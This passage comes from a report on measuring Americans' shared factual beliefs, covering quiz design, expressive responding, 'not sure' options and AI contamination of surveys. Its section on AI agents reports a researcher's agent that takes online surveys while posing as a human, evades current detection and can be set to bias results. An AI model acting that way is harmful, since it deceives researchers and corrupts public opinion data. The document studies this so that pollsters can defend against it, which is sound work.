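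A panel recruited from both parties could help head off the complaints. It seems better for the panel to judge each statement by a published standard of evidence than to include only the statements whose answers every member accepts, because requiring agreement would remove the facts that partisans dispute and make the baseline look stronger than it is. The panel could record any dissent, and the survey could report results with and without the statements that drew it.

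### Drawing a sample from an endless supply

Angelucci and Prat illustrate the selection problem with a 1993 study by Price and Zaller, which tested recall of 16 news stories. Sixty-five percent of participants remembered President Bush's trip to Europe, but only 14 percent remembered a debate in Congress about insurance against very large medical bills. A researcher could make the same public look ignorant or well informed by choosing between such stories.

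Their own protocol starts from the politics stories on the Reuters news wire, about 80 a week. They recruited three journalists through Columbia University's journalism school. Each week, each journalist picked the five most important stories, with no more than one per event. At the end of the month the researchers dropped stories that were not about the federal government, and one journalist grouped the rest by event. The panel then ranked the events, and the top three went into the quiz as short past-tense statements, such as "The US Senate acquitted Trump of impeachment charges". Picking stories every week kept the journalists from favouring the most recent events.

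False stories are harder to select because there is no natural way to pick the month's most important falsehood. Angelucci and Prat used two methods. In some quizzes, the journalists invented three plausible stories of about the same length and style as the true ones, and avoided just negating something that had happened. In others, Snopes supplied three claims about the federal government that it had recently rated false. People are more likely to have already seen the Snopes stories, but the invented ones are closer in tone to the true stories. Respondents picked each kind 25 percent of the time on average, which suggests that the choice of method matters little.

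The choice of individual stories matters much more. The share of respondents who picked the true story ranged from 36 to 97 percent across stories, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a pollster drew three new true stories at random from a similar pool each month, the monthly average would typically be nearly 9 points (15 ÷ √3) from the long-run average. Two months would typically differ by about 12 points, even if the public had not changed. With twelve true stories a month, they would still typically differ by about 6 points.

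To deal with this, Angelucci and Prat estimated the difficulty of each story at the same time as the discernment of each person. In their model, the log odds that person i gives to story j being true (the natural logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) are

z = γⱼ × θᵢ × δᵗ + α × bⱼ × pᵢ + λᵢ + random noise

Here θ is the person's discernment and γ is how easy the story is to judge, which is usually positive for true stories and negative for false ones. The variable t is the number of months since the story, and δ is how people's grasp of it changes as it ages. In the second term, b is how well the story reflects on the Republican Party, p is the person's partisanship, and α is how much the match between them matters. The last term before the noise, λ, is the general credulity that these quizzes cannot measure. To find b, the researchers asked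 respondents after each quiz to rate how each statement reflected on the Republicans, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The true stories averaged 2.91, the journalists' fakes 2.92 and the Snopes fakes 3.13, so none of the lists leaned far to either side. Any pollster could easily run the same check.

The model produces the best-known results. Given a typical true story and a typical fake one, 82 percent of Americans would pick the true one. An estimated 47 percent would give odds of at least nine to one in its favour, 3 percent would give the same odds in favour of the fake, and the other half are less certain. At odds of at least three to one, the figures are 66 and 8 percent. Respondents only picked stories, and the researchers inferred the odds from the pattern of picks, so the 47 percent depends more on the model's assumptions than the 82 percent does.

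The partisan effect of 2 points is small compared with the effects of age, education, gender, income and ethnicity, which are each 4 to 6 points. This counts against the idea that the parties live in separate factual worlds, at least for the most prominent news. The parties may still interpret that news differently. Angelucci told the AEA that people who agree about which stories are true still "draw completely different conclusions" from them. Payment for correct answers may also have reduced partisan guessing. The surveys ended in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and there has been no matching measurement since. Angelucci and Prat say that they cannot tell whether discernment has risen or fallen in recent decades.

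### A new list of claims every month

The Reality Gap Index is the share of Americans who believe at least one of three false claims. NewsGuard's analysts choose the claims by how viral, widespread, influential and potentially harmful they are, and the polling company YouGov asks 1,000 adults about them. The table shows the answers for June 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025) and July (NewsGuard, *July's Reality Gap Index Hits 64*).

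| Month | False claim | True (%) | Not sure (%) | False (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Two senators spent $800,000 of public money on hotels in Ukraine | 27 | 57 | 17 |
| June | Pallets of bricks were planted to arm protesters in Los Angeles | 24 | 43 | 33 |
| June | White South Africans face a "white genocide" | 26 | 33 | 40 |
| July | Trump's cuts kept the weather service from issuing timely flood alerts in Texas | 37.5 | 28.3 | 34.1 |
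| July | An alligator-infested moat surrounds a Florida detention centre | 36.5 | 30.0 | 33.5 |
| July | The man suspected of shooting Minnesota lawmakers is a Democrat | 14.7 | 54.8 | 30.5 |

The index rose from 49 percent in June to 64 in July, while average belief in a single claim rose only from 25.7 to 29.6 percent. The two figures can move differently because the index also depends on whether the same people believe several claims. June's index could have been anything from 27 percent, if everyone who believed any claim had believed the hotel story, to 77 percent, if nobody had believed more than one claim. Adding the shares believing each of the three claims and dividing by the index gives the average number of claims each believer accepted, which was 1.57 in June and 1.39 in July. If that number had stayed at 1.57, July's index would have been about 56. So roughly half of the 15-point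 rise came from beliefs being spread over more people.

The claims probably explain this. One of July's claims made the Trump administration look bad and another made Democrats look bad, so they likely appealed to different people. Two claims that flatter the same party would tend to appeal to the same people, which would keep the index down. An analyst could unintentionally raise or lower the index by choosing a mix of claims that appeals to both parties one month and only claims that appeal to one party the next.

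The index fell just as sharply at the end of the year. beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans Believed Top False Claims in 2025* quotes NewsGuard's summary, which gives an average of 50 percent for the first six months and 46 percent once December is included. That implies a December reading of around 22 percent. Americans' gullibility is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in a month, and NewsGuard acknowledges that the monthly swings may have more to do with the speed, spread and appeal of particular claims. Reach alone does not explain the swings. The claim about the Minnesota suspect had 96.2 million views on X, four times as many as the alligator moat claim, but far fewer people believed it.

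NewsGuard switched from monthly to quarterly surveys in 2026. The eighth edition covers the first quarter, and NewsGuard's list of reports showed no later one in September. The switch makes comparison with 2025 even harder. The three most prominent claims of a quarter are chosen from a larger pool than those of a month, so more people are likely to have heard and believed them.

Because every claim in the survey is false, general doubt would improve the score, and a public that rejected every report, true or false, would score zero, the best possible result. The index is still a useful record of which false claims people believed in a particular month, which a fixed list of questions cannot provide. But it is of very little use for tracking changes in the shared factual baseline.

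### Asking people whether the parties agree

Pew's question has the opposite weakness, because its result barely changes. In March 2025, 80 percent of Americans told Pew that Republican and Democratic voters disagree on basic facts as well as on policies. In 2016, 81 percent said the same of Donald Trump's and Hillary Clinton's supporters. Shearer calls the view essentially unchanged, although the two surveys named different groups of people. Republicans and Democrats give similar answers (79 and 83 percent).

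A figure this close to its maximum rises less when people's impressions worsen. Suppose people's impressions of how badly the parties disagree follow a bell curve, and everyone whose impression passes a certain point answers "cannot agree". If all of these impressions worsened by a quarter of a standard deviation, a figure that started at 50 percent would rise to 60, while one that started at 80 would rise only to 86. Pew's large sample would probably still detect a 6-point rise, so the question is less sensitive but still useful. But people who already think the parties cannot agree have no way to report that things have got worse.

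It is also unclear what people mean by their answer. When Pew asked those who saw no agreement why, 67 percent said a major reason was that partisans interpret the same information differently, while only 53 percent said it was that partisans get different information. Many respondents therefore seem to be describing a dispute about what the facts mean, which can be bitter even when both sides accept the same unemployment figure.

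Perceptions still matter for common knowledge, but a better question would name a fact and ask for a number, such as "Out of every 100 Republican voters, how many do you think would say that this statement is true?" The average guess can rise or fall, and the pollster could check its accuracy against the share of Republican voters who do say the statement is true.

### Offering "not sure"

Many people who do not know the answer to a political question guess based on their loyalties. A Republican who has never looked up the federal deficit under Barack Obama may reason that Democrats are careless with money and answer that it rose. If the survey pushes people to answer even when they do not know, these guesses show up as a difference in belief.

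Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023), in *A Measurement Gap?*, tested how much this matters. In mid-2017 they randomly assigned 1,253 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to one of four versions of the same nine questions. The topics included Obama's birthplace, voter fraud, global warming and the MMR vaccine. They measured the partisan gap as how much more often people answered correctly when the right answer suited their party than when it did not.

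The first version imitated commercial polls. It had no "don't know" option, and its questions contained background information and remarks such as "some people believe Barack Obama was not born in the United States". The gap was 35 points. Dropping those remarks made no real difference (38 points). The third version added a "don't know" option and an introduction saying it was fine not to know the answers, and the gap fell to 21 points. Removing the background information as well left the gap at 22 points.

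Shen and colleagues say the common wording inflates the gap by 40 percent, which is the 14-point fall divided by the original 35 points. Measured from the lower figure of 21 points, the common wording makes the gap two-thirds larger. The third version changed both the introduction and the answer options, so it is unclear from the experiment which change had the larger effect. The sample was not nationally representative, and the researchers chose questions about well-known partisan myths, so the effect may be smaller with a more ordinary list of questions. But the problem is widespread, since an earlier analysis they cite found that fewer than 9 percent of 180 media polls offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure" option.

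Mentioning a party has a similar effect. In 2012 Shen and colleagues had YouGov ask 2,000 people whether unemployment and the budget deficit had gone up or down since the 2010 midterm elections. Half the time the question described the midterms as when Republicans regained control of Congress, and half the time as when Democrats kept the Senate. The share who answered correctly was 14 points higher on unemployment and 18 points higher on the deficit when the description gave people a partisan reason to choose the right answer than when it gave them a partisan reason to choose the wrong one.

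Inflation of this kind matters less for tracking a trend if it stays constant. A survey that has never offered "don't know" exaggerates the gap every year, but the change from year to year may still be about right. If a pollster improves the wording partway through the series, the gap could appear to narrow by 14 points from one survey to the next. The inflation might also drift without any change in wording. If chatbot users feel better informed and become readier to guess, a survey without a "don't know" option would record a wider gap even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

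In a 2023 KFF poll, 70 percent of people said they were not sure whether the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, had set up a government panel to make end-of-life decisions for people on Medicare. Only 8 percent wrongly said that it had, and 23 percent correctly said that it had not. A yes-or-no question would have forced the unsure 70 percent to choose an answer. KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* reports a later poll in which 39 percent were not sure whether undocumented immigrants can get coverage under the same law. Similar shares of Republicans (57 percent) and Democrats (52 percent) correctly said that they cannot, even though the subject is contentious.

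People who answer "not sure" about a fact don't share it, though they don't hold opposing beliefs either. They are also the people a persuasive fake or a well-informed chatbot could most easily sway. The share answering "not sure" is therefore worth tracking separately, by party. If that share rose for true statements, it would be one of the clearest signs of general doubt.

### Recording confidence

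KFF asked the same people whether ten other false claims were definitely true, probably true, probably false or definitely false. For most claims, between a fifth and a third of adults chose one of the two "true" answers, but for every claim, fewer than a fifth chose "definitely true". KFF calls the people who answered "probably true" or "probably false" the "malleable middle".

Asking whether people had heard each claim before was just as informative. Sixty percent of adults said it was probably or definitely true that "armed school police guards have been proven to prevent school shootings", but only 35 percent both believed the claim and had heard it before. The other 25 percent believed it but did not remember hearing it before the survey. They were reacting to its plausibility, and may not have held the false belief outside the survey. The word "proven" also makes the answers harder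 to interpret, because a person who thinks that guards help but knows of no good study has no obvious answer to give. Statements work better when they make a single claim about what happened or what a named body measured.

How a pollster scores confidence can change the size of the partisan gap. Suppose 60 percent of party A call a statement true (20 percent definitely, 40 percent probably), compared with 40 percent of party B (15 percent definitely, 25 percent probably). The gap is 20 points if every "true" answer counts and 5 points if only the definite ones do. Shen and colleagues found that the gap shrinks by up to half when only confident correct answers count as knowledge. They take this to mean that supporters of the two parties are less divided over facts, but also less informed, than ordinary polls suggest.

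The strict score is not reliable on its own, because some people say "definitely" much more readily than others. A sensible compromise is to offer five answers, KFF's four plus "not sure" in the middle, after an introduction that tells people it is fine not to know. The pollster can then publish the gap both ways. The graded answers also let the pollster calculate the area under the curve, as Higham and colleagues recommend. Because people judge each statement separately, this format can detect a general rise in doubt, which Angelucci and Prat's quizzes cannot.

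### Anchor questions and rotating ones

A survey that tracks the factual baseline over years needs two kinds of statement. Anchor statements keep the same wording in every round, so a change in the answers cannot come from a change in the statements. Rotating statements are new each round and test whether people can judge the claims circulating at the time, including those made with AI.

Questions about recent news make poor anchors. When Angelucci and Prat repeated old quizzes, the chance of success on a typical pair of stories fell by 2 to 3 percentage points for each month since the stories were new. If that rate held for half a year, a repeated quiz would show a drop of 12 to 18 points from forgetting alone. Better anchors are questions about facts that do not age, such as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, and questions whose wording stays fixed while the right answer changes, such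 as whether the official unemployment rate has risen or fallen over the past year. Some should be exact copies of questions that pollsters asked representative samples before November 2022, because it is too late to ask the public what it believed before chatbots arrived. If those old questions had no "don't know" option, the copies should not have one either, so that their faults stay constant.

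A first version could reasonably use 12 anchors and 12 rotating statements. In each set, half should be true and half false, and each half should contain equal numbers that flatter each party. The pollster can check this balance with ratings like those Angelucci and Prat collected. A few statements about sport and entertainment would be a useful control. Angelucci and Prat found that Americans were about as discerning on those subjects as on national politics, so if political discernment fell while the control held steady, the cause would probably lie in politics or political media. The pollster should choose the rotating statements by a published rule like the journalists' protocol, and record which of them spread through AI-made images, audio or text so that analysts can compare belief in those with belief in the rest.

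The anchors also make it possible to compare rotating statements from different surveys. Test-makers use the same technique, known as common-item equating, to compare exams that have different questions. In its simplest form, if p is the share of people who judge a statement correctly, then

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = θ − d

where θ is the public's discernment and d is the difficulty of the statement. With only new statements in each survey, nobody can separate the two, because a worse score fits a less discerning public just as well as it fits harder statements. The anchors solve this because their difficulty stays the same, so any change in their scores has to come from θ.

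Suppose people judge 70 percent of the anchors and 60 percent of the rotating statements correctly in the first survey. In the second survey, they judge 65 percent of the same anchors and 50 percent of the new rotating statements correctly. For the anchors, the left-hand side of the equation falls from 0.85 to 0.62, so θ has fallen by 0.23. If the new rotating statements had been as hard as the old ones, that fall would have taken their score from 60 percent to about 54 percent. The other 4 points of the drop came from harder statements. This shortcut treats all respondents as alike, whereas a full analysis would estimate each person's discernment from their individual answers, as Angelucci and Prat did. The analysis also has to treat each party separately, and true and false statements separately. Otherwise, under general doubt, worse scores on the true statements and better scores on the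 false ones would cancel out.

The method fails if an anchor itself becomes harder, for example because a politician starts to dispute it. With 12 anchors, one statement whose score drops by 12 points lowers the average by only one point, and it stands out because the other 11 have not moved. The pollster should leave that statement out of the linking calculation and report it separately, by name, with each party's answers. Test-makers would normally drop such a question, but a fact that one party has stopped accepting is part of the loss the survey is meant to find.

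The pollster will eventually have to reword or replace an anchor. When that happens, one survey should give a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one. The difference between the halves measures the effect of the change, much as random assignment did for Shen and colleagues. If Pew had done this in 2025, it could have estimated how much of the apparent stability since 2016 came from asking about "Republican and Democratic voters" instead of Trump's and Clinton's supporters.

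## Separating real beliefs from party loyalty, guesses and AI-written answers

Even a carefully worded question with a "not sure" option records only what people tell a pollster. Their answers may favour their party more than their actual beliefs do, which political scientists call expressive responding. If this explained most of the partisan gap, the shared factual baseline would be much stronger than polls suggest. Pollsters now also have to consider whether a respondent got the answer from a chatbot, or whether a person took the survey at all.

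### Cheering for a party and reasoning from it

Suppose unemployment has fallen over the past year, but an opposition supporter tells a pollster that it has risen. One explanation is that she has read that it fell and deliberately misreports it because she doesn't want to give the government credit. The other, which researchers call congenial inference, is that she never saw the figure and works out an answer on the spot. She starts from her low opinion of the government and remembers the shop that closed on her street, but doesn't think of the two neighbours who have just found jobs.

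A poll respondent who misreports her belief still knows the fact, so the poll exaggerates the damage to the shared baseline. A respondent who infers her answer from her politics doesn't know the fact, and she will probably reach the same conclusion when she argues with friends or decides how to vote. But she might accept the official figure if somebody showed it to her.

Misreported survey answers do some harm themselves. If newspapers print an inflated gap between the parties' beliefs, each party's supporters come to believe that the other side rejects facts it privately accepts, so fewer facts are common knowledge.

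### Paying people to be accurate

The most common test is to pay a random part of the sample for correct answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, model a person choosing between two answers, one of which flatters her party. Let p be the probability she gives to the flattering answer being true, c the pleasure she takes in cheering for her party, and I the payment for a correct answer, all measured on the same scale as the satisfaction of answering honestly. She gives the flattering answer if

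c ≥ (1 + I) × (1 − 2p)

Someone who thinks the flattering answer is only 30 percent likely to be true will still give it without payment if her c is at least 0.4. If the payment I is 1, her c has to be at least 0.8, so payment makes some cheerleaders answer honestly. But for someone who has no idea (p = 0.5), the threshold is zero whatever the payment, because she has no better answer to give and loses nothing by cheering. To reach people like her, the researchers also paid some respondents for saying "don't know".

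Their first experiment, in October 2008, surveyed 419 Democrats and Republicans online through YouGov. Respondents had 20 seconds per question, and for about half of them, chosen at random, each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift card. The researchers placed every answer on a scale from the most Republican option to the most Democratic. On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed, the gap averaged 11.8 percent of the scale among respondents without the incentive and 5.3 percent among those with it. The researchers estimated that a correct answer was worth about 17 cents to a respondent, so over half of the gap seems to have come from people who valued cheering for their party at less than that.

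The second experiment recruited people on Mechanical Turk in 2012 and paid them between 10 cents and a dollar per correct answer. One group could also earn a fifth to a third of that amount by choosing "don't know". Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* gives the results from the 2015 journal version. The gap was 14.5 percent of the scale without payment, 5.8 percent with payment for correct answers, and 2.8 percent when "don't know" also earned money.

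The near-agreement in the last of these figures is partly a result of the scoring. People in that group chose "don't know" close to half the time, and the researchers scored each of those answers at the neutral point of the scale. Moving a random half of the people behind the 5.8 figure to the neutral point would have cut the gap to 2.9, even if nobody else changed an answer. Malka and Adelman add that the unpaid group had no "don't know" option, so some of its members may have sincerely given a best guess based on their trust in a party. Still, someone who admits ignorance for a few cents probably didn't hold a firm false belief.

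Payment experiments on other questions have had mixed results. Prior, Sood and Khanna asked about economic conditions under George W. Bush and measured how much more often people erred in their party's favour than against it. Payment cut that bias from 9.9 to 3.8 percent, but had no effect when the questions reminded people that Bush had been president. Peterson and Iyengar asked about bitterly disputed subjects, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016, and mostly found partisan gaps of 30 to 50 points. According to Malka and Adelman's summary, payment closed about a third of the gap on those subjects and none of the gap on COVID-19.

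Paying people for correct answers can also change their answers without revealing their real beliefs. They may look the answer up, or give the one they think the researchers consider correct. A pollster can reduce the second problem by naming the source in the question, such as by asking for the official unemployment rate.

### Requests, lists and photographs

A cheaper method is to ask people to answer honestly, or to promise that they will. This gives them no reason to look up answers, but it has little effect. Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, reviewed two decades of American research on expressive responding and found that requests and pledges narrowed the partisan difference by about 2 percent of the scale, compared with 6 percent for payment. Asking people what they think of the president before asking about the economy had a similarly small effect.

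Researchers borrowed the list experiment from surveys about illegal behaviour. One random half of the sample sees three statements, and the other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one. People say only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any single statement. If the first group averages 1.40 and the second 1.65, about 25 percent of people believe the sensitive statement. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. If 2,000 people take part and their counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, compared with 2 points for a direct question to all 2,000. None of the list experiments in Graham's review found expressive responding, where people claim beliefs they don't hold to show support for their side. This may be because secrecy removes the fear of being judged but not the enjoyment of supporting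 one's side.

The clearest evidence that people deliberately misreport their beliefs comes from a study by Schaffner and Luks. They showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, labelled only A and B, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's was plainly larger, but about 15 percent of Republicans chose the Trump photograph, compared with 4 percent of Democrats. Poor eyesight seems unlikely to explain the difference. However, the method works only for beliefs that nobody could sincerely hold, and researchers have not found another such belief to test.

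Administrative records can occasionally separate real beliefs from party loyalty too. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, many Florida Republicans whose records showed they usually voted by mail told a survey that they usually voted in person. Few factual beliefs can be checked against such records, though.

### How much of the gap is expressive

Graham's review reanalysed the original data from 44 studies, with a total of about 71,000 respondents and 52 treatments meant to reduce expressive responding. The average partisan difference was about 19 percent of the scale without treatment and about 14 percent with it, a reduction of about a quarter. Across 242 questions, the correlation between the average Democrat's answers and the average Republican's was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it.

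These figures come from questions that researchers chose because they expected partisan bias, so a more ordinary list would probably show more agreement. But some treatments may have been too weak to remove all the expressive responding, in which case the estimate of a quarter is too low. The evidence was strongest on economic conditions, guns and immigration, and weakest on COVID-19. Both accounts predict more expressive responding among strong partisans, who have more reason to cheer, and among well-educated people, who know better which answer helps their side. Graham found little sign of either pattern, so the balance between misreporting and biased reasoning remains unclear.

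*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a spring 2025 experiment in which participants could not look up the answers because the government had not yet published them. More than 2,800 American adults from the survey platform Prolific predicted the next figures for GDP growth, unemployment and inflation, and a random group could earn a $2 bonus for a correct prediction. Democrats had rated the economy much more highly than Republicans did in November 2024, but by April 2025 Republicans were more optimistic.

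Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats' without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a reduction that was not statistically significant. People who could earn the bonus took longer over the questions and were more likely to look up information, but the bonus made little difference to the reasoning they wrote down beforehand. Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, though he did not rule out a small expressive effect. The gap fell by 14 percent, compared with the roughly 25 percent expected from his review.

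Bets on future figures are a good test of sincerity, but they measure the shared baseline poorly because two people can accept the last published unemployment rate and sincerely disagree about the next one. The mean gap also misses partisans trading places, because it ignores which side is higher. If Republicans were 10 points gloomier than Democrats before an election and 10 points more cheerful after it, the mean gap would be 10 both times. The pollster should publish the direction of each gap as well as its size.

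### Whether insincere answers matter anyway

Malka and Adelman reviewed 12 articles and found no convincing evidence that insincerity explains a large part of the gap on divisive subjects. Berinsky (2017) found similar evidence in *Telling the truth about believing the lies*. He tried several ways to get people to be candid about political rumours, including the rumour among Republicans that Obama is a Muslim, and the shares endorsing them did not fall.

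Some researchers argue that an insincere answer can be a better guide to behaviour than a sincere one, because outside a survey friends and fellow partisans reward loyalty and nobody pays for accuracy. Bullock and colleagues found that people's unpaid answers were more closely related to how they voted than their paid answers were. In Robbett and Matthews's experiment, the partisan gap was about 5 points when each person's own answer decided whether they earned the money, and about 13 when the group voted on the answer.

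Graham replies that people who act as if they believe a claim should not count as believers if they don't believe it. His argument is stronger for measuring a factual baseline, because the baseline consists of what people accept as fact, and votes depend on much else. A study by Bisgaard, which Malka and Adelman cite in support of their own side, even suggests that partisans shared a baseline while disagreeing about who deserved credit or blame. It found that they often accepted unwelcome economic news and then changed their minds about how responsible the government was for it.

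Malka and Adelman's argument still gives a pollster good reason to publish the unpaid answers alongside the paid ones, because the unpaid answers may predict politics better. The pollster should also track the difference between the two. If the sincere gap stayed at 14 points while the expressive share of the measured gap grew from 25 to 35 percent in a bitter election year, the measured gap would rise from about 19 points to 21.5, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. The pollster can detect this by giving a random part of the sample the paid version in every survey.

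Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) suggest a cheaper way to spot partisan answers. Using daily Gallup data, they found that questions about society as a whole were the most likely to draw political answers, while reports of personal finances were less sensitive to partisanship. If supporters of the losing party suddenly call the national economy a wreck but report no change in their own finances, the shift probably reflects politics more than experience.

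### AI agents that take surveys

Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025) describes an AI agent he built to fill in online surveys on its own. The agent mimicked a human persona and evaded current detection methods. Such agents can also be "trivially programmed to systematically bias online survey outcomes", according to a passage quoted in Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling* (2025). Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

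This proves that an attack is possible, but researchers disagree about how often attacks happen. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated their case by conflating distinct risks. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and they then posted it themselves. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* reports on a study whose answer was "not yet". Two of the study's researchers work for Prolific, as does one of Rothschild's co-authors, and Prolific makes its money by supplying survey respondents. But Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online survey data and was not involved in the study, called it rigorous.

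Pinzón thinks coordinated fraud by people, some of whom use language models, is part of a broader problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, who found people trading tips on how to get into paid surveys and selling each other Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Many respondents who looked like bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. AI agents that could answer surveys for them are getting better and cheaper, so the reassuring results of a study from early 2026 may not hold for long.

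In the earlier example, 70 percent of party A and 45 percent of party B believe a true statement. The table shows how the gap a pollster measures would change if 10 percent of the answers were contaminated in different ways.

| Who gives the contaminated answers | A (%) | B (%) | Gap (points) | Likely signs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 45 | 25 | |
| People or bots clicking at random | 68 | 45.5 | 22.5 | Very fast or contradictory answers |
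| People copying a chatbot's correct answer | 73 | 50.5 | 22.5 | Window switching, pauses, fewer "not sure" answers |
| People copying a chatbot's wrong answer | 63 | 40.5 | 22.5 | The same, plus an identical error in both parties |
| AI agents acting out a party stereotype | 73 | 40.5 | 32.5 | Unusually uniform answers within each party |
| AI agents posing only as B's supporters and denying the statement | 70 | 40.5 | 29.5 | A sudden shift in one party on one subject |

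Contamination that is the same in both parties multiplies the gap between them by 0.9 in this example, whether the extra answers are right, wrong or random. A slow rise in careless clicking or chatbot use would therefore look like growing agreement. AI agents that imitate partisans badly would make the parties look more divided.

Random clicking also looks like shared error. It pulls belief in true and false statements towards 50 percent, so if a tenth of the sample clicks at random, discernment shrinks by a tenth. It also makes rare beliefs look common. If 2 percent of people really believe a false claim, the same amount of random clicking will make the survey show nearly 7 percent. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Keeter, 2024) describes how a poll of people who had signed up online may have misled the public in a similar way about Holocaust denial among young Americans.

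### People who ask a chatbot for the answer

A real person may answer a survey's easy questions alone and put the hard ones to a chatbot. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even when it appeared on screen unrequested. People with the advice were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled.

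Copying AI-written answers would bias several measures in a factual survey. The partisan gap would narrow if supporters of both parties copied the same answer. Fewer people would answer "not sure", so researchers might miss the start of general doubt. More people would choose "definitely", and the partisan gap measured from confident answers alone might grow while the gap across all answers shrank.

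Paying survey respondents for accuracy could increase or reduce their use of outside help. Graham's $2 bonus made people more likely to look up information. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people sought and followed the AI's advice less when they were rewarded for right answers and penalised for wrong ones, although they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. A pollster who pays for correct answers should probably deduct something for wrong ones, and should test whether the deduction discourages chatbot use when the chatbot is usually right.

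Open-ended questions, where people answer in their own words, are also vulnerable to AI-written answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) studied participants who used language models to write such answers, and warned that this makes the answers more alike. If a survey asks people why they believe a claim, polished and near-identical explanations from supporters of both parties may be a sign that AI wrote them.

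Looking up answers is a problem only if the survey is meant to measure what people already know. A shared factual baseline includes both common knowledge and accepted ways of checking facts, and supporters of rival parties who ask a chatbot and accept its answer share a way of checking. A pollster can measure both by telling a random half of the sample not to look anything up and telling the other half to check whatever they like. Answers from the first half show how far the parties agree unaided, and answers from the second show whether they agree after checking, as raters in the crowdworker study sometimes did after doing research.

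### Simulated respondents

Some companies have stopped surveying people and instead ask a language model how people would answer. The more elaborate versions build a "digital twin" of each real person by giving the model detailed information about that person. Companies are drawn to this method because it is cheaper. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents*. Verasight, itself a survey company, reports that Gallup and other pollsters have begun to research the technology or launch products based on it.

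In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a comparison of AI-simulated respondents, or "twins", with its own surveys. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal when they were not. If the same happened with parties, the partisan gap would look too wide and the spread within each party too narrow, and both errors would inflate the cluster-polarization coefficient.

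Other tests suggest that a simple correction would not fix this. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality American and Canadian surveys on seven subjects. The models understated group differences on some subjects and exaggerated them on others. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's overall average. This is a serious problem for pollsters studying gaps between groups, because using the average assumes there are none. The groups were demographic, though, and results for parties could differ.

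AI "digital twins" are chatbots given detailed information about real people. Across 164 outcomes, they predicted those people's answers only slightly better than a generic chatbot persona did, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five distortions in the twins' answers.

Even accurate twins would be unsuitable here because they work from past text and surveys. If people began to believe something new in March, a twin built in January would miss it. This would probably affect the rotating statements most, since they are meant to catch new falsehoods. Researchers should disclose when a survey uses simulated respondents, and should never put its figures in the same time series as answers from people, because switching between the two could look like a change in the baseline.

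### Keeping the survey human

Probability panels protect best against invented respondents. The pollster draws households at random from a nearly complete list of addresses and invites the people who live there, so a fraudster cannot sign up AI agents. Opt-in panels let anyone join, usually for money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents from opt-in panels generally improves the data, but no single method reliably solves the problem.

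A probability panel costs more, and it cannot stop a genuine member from consulting a chatbot or having an agent fill in the whole questionnaire. Identity checks have the same limit, because they can confirm that an account belongs to a real person with only one account, but not who is answering today. They may also put off people who distrust institutions, and losing those people would hide the general doubt the survey is meant to detect. It seems better to verify identity once, by post when a household joins, than to demand a passport before every questionnaire. The pollster should also ask about trust at recruitment and report how many distrustful people later drop out.

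The best evidence of chatbot use is paradata, which are records of how a person took the survey, such as the time spent on each question and whether they switched to another window. Graham collected both in 2025. Window switching is easy to log, but it doesn't catch people who use a chatbot on their phone, and a long pause on an easy question may only mean that the person was interrupted. Pollsters should therefore flag suspicious answers and publish the results with and without them. Deleting those answers might remove the more conscientious people, who check things.

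Catch questions, which ask for obscure facts that few people know, are harder to evade. Bullock and colleagues asked for a historical price of gold and the date of Bangladesh's independence to find out whether people were looking up answers, and saw little evidence of it. Their 20-second limit made cheating difficult in 2008, but someone with a chatbot open could now manage it. Pollsters could track cheating over time by including two or three catch questions of equal difficulty in each survey. If the share of correct answers rose from 3 percent to 15 percent over two years, the rise would probably not reflect better knowledge, and the pollster should suspect that chatbots also produced some of the apparent gains on other questions.

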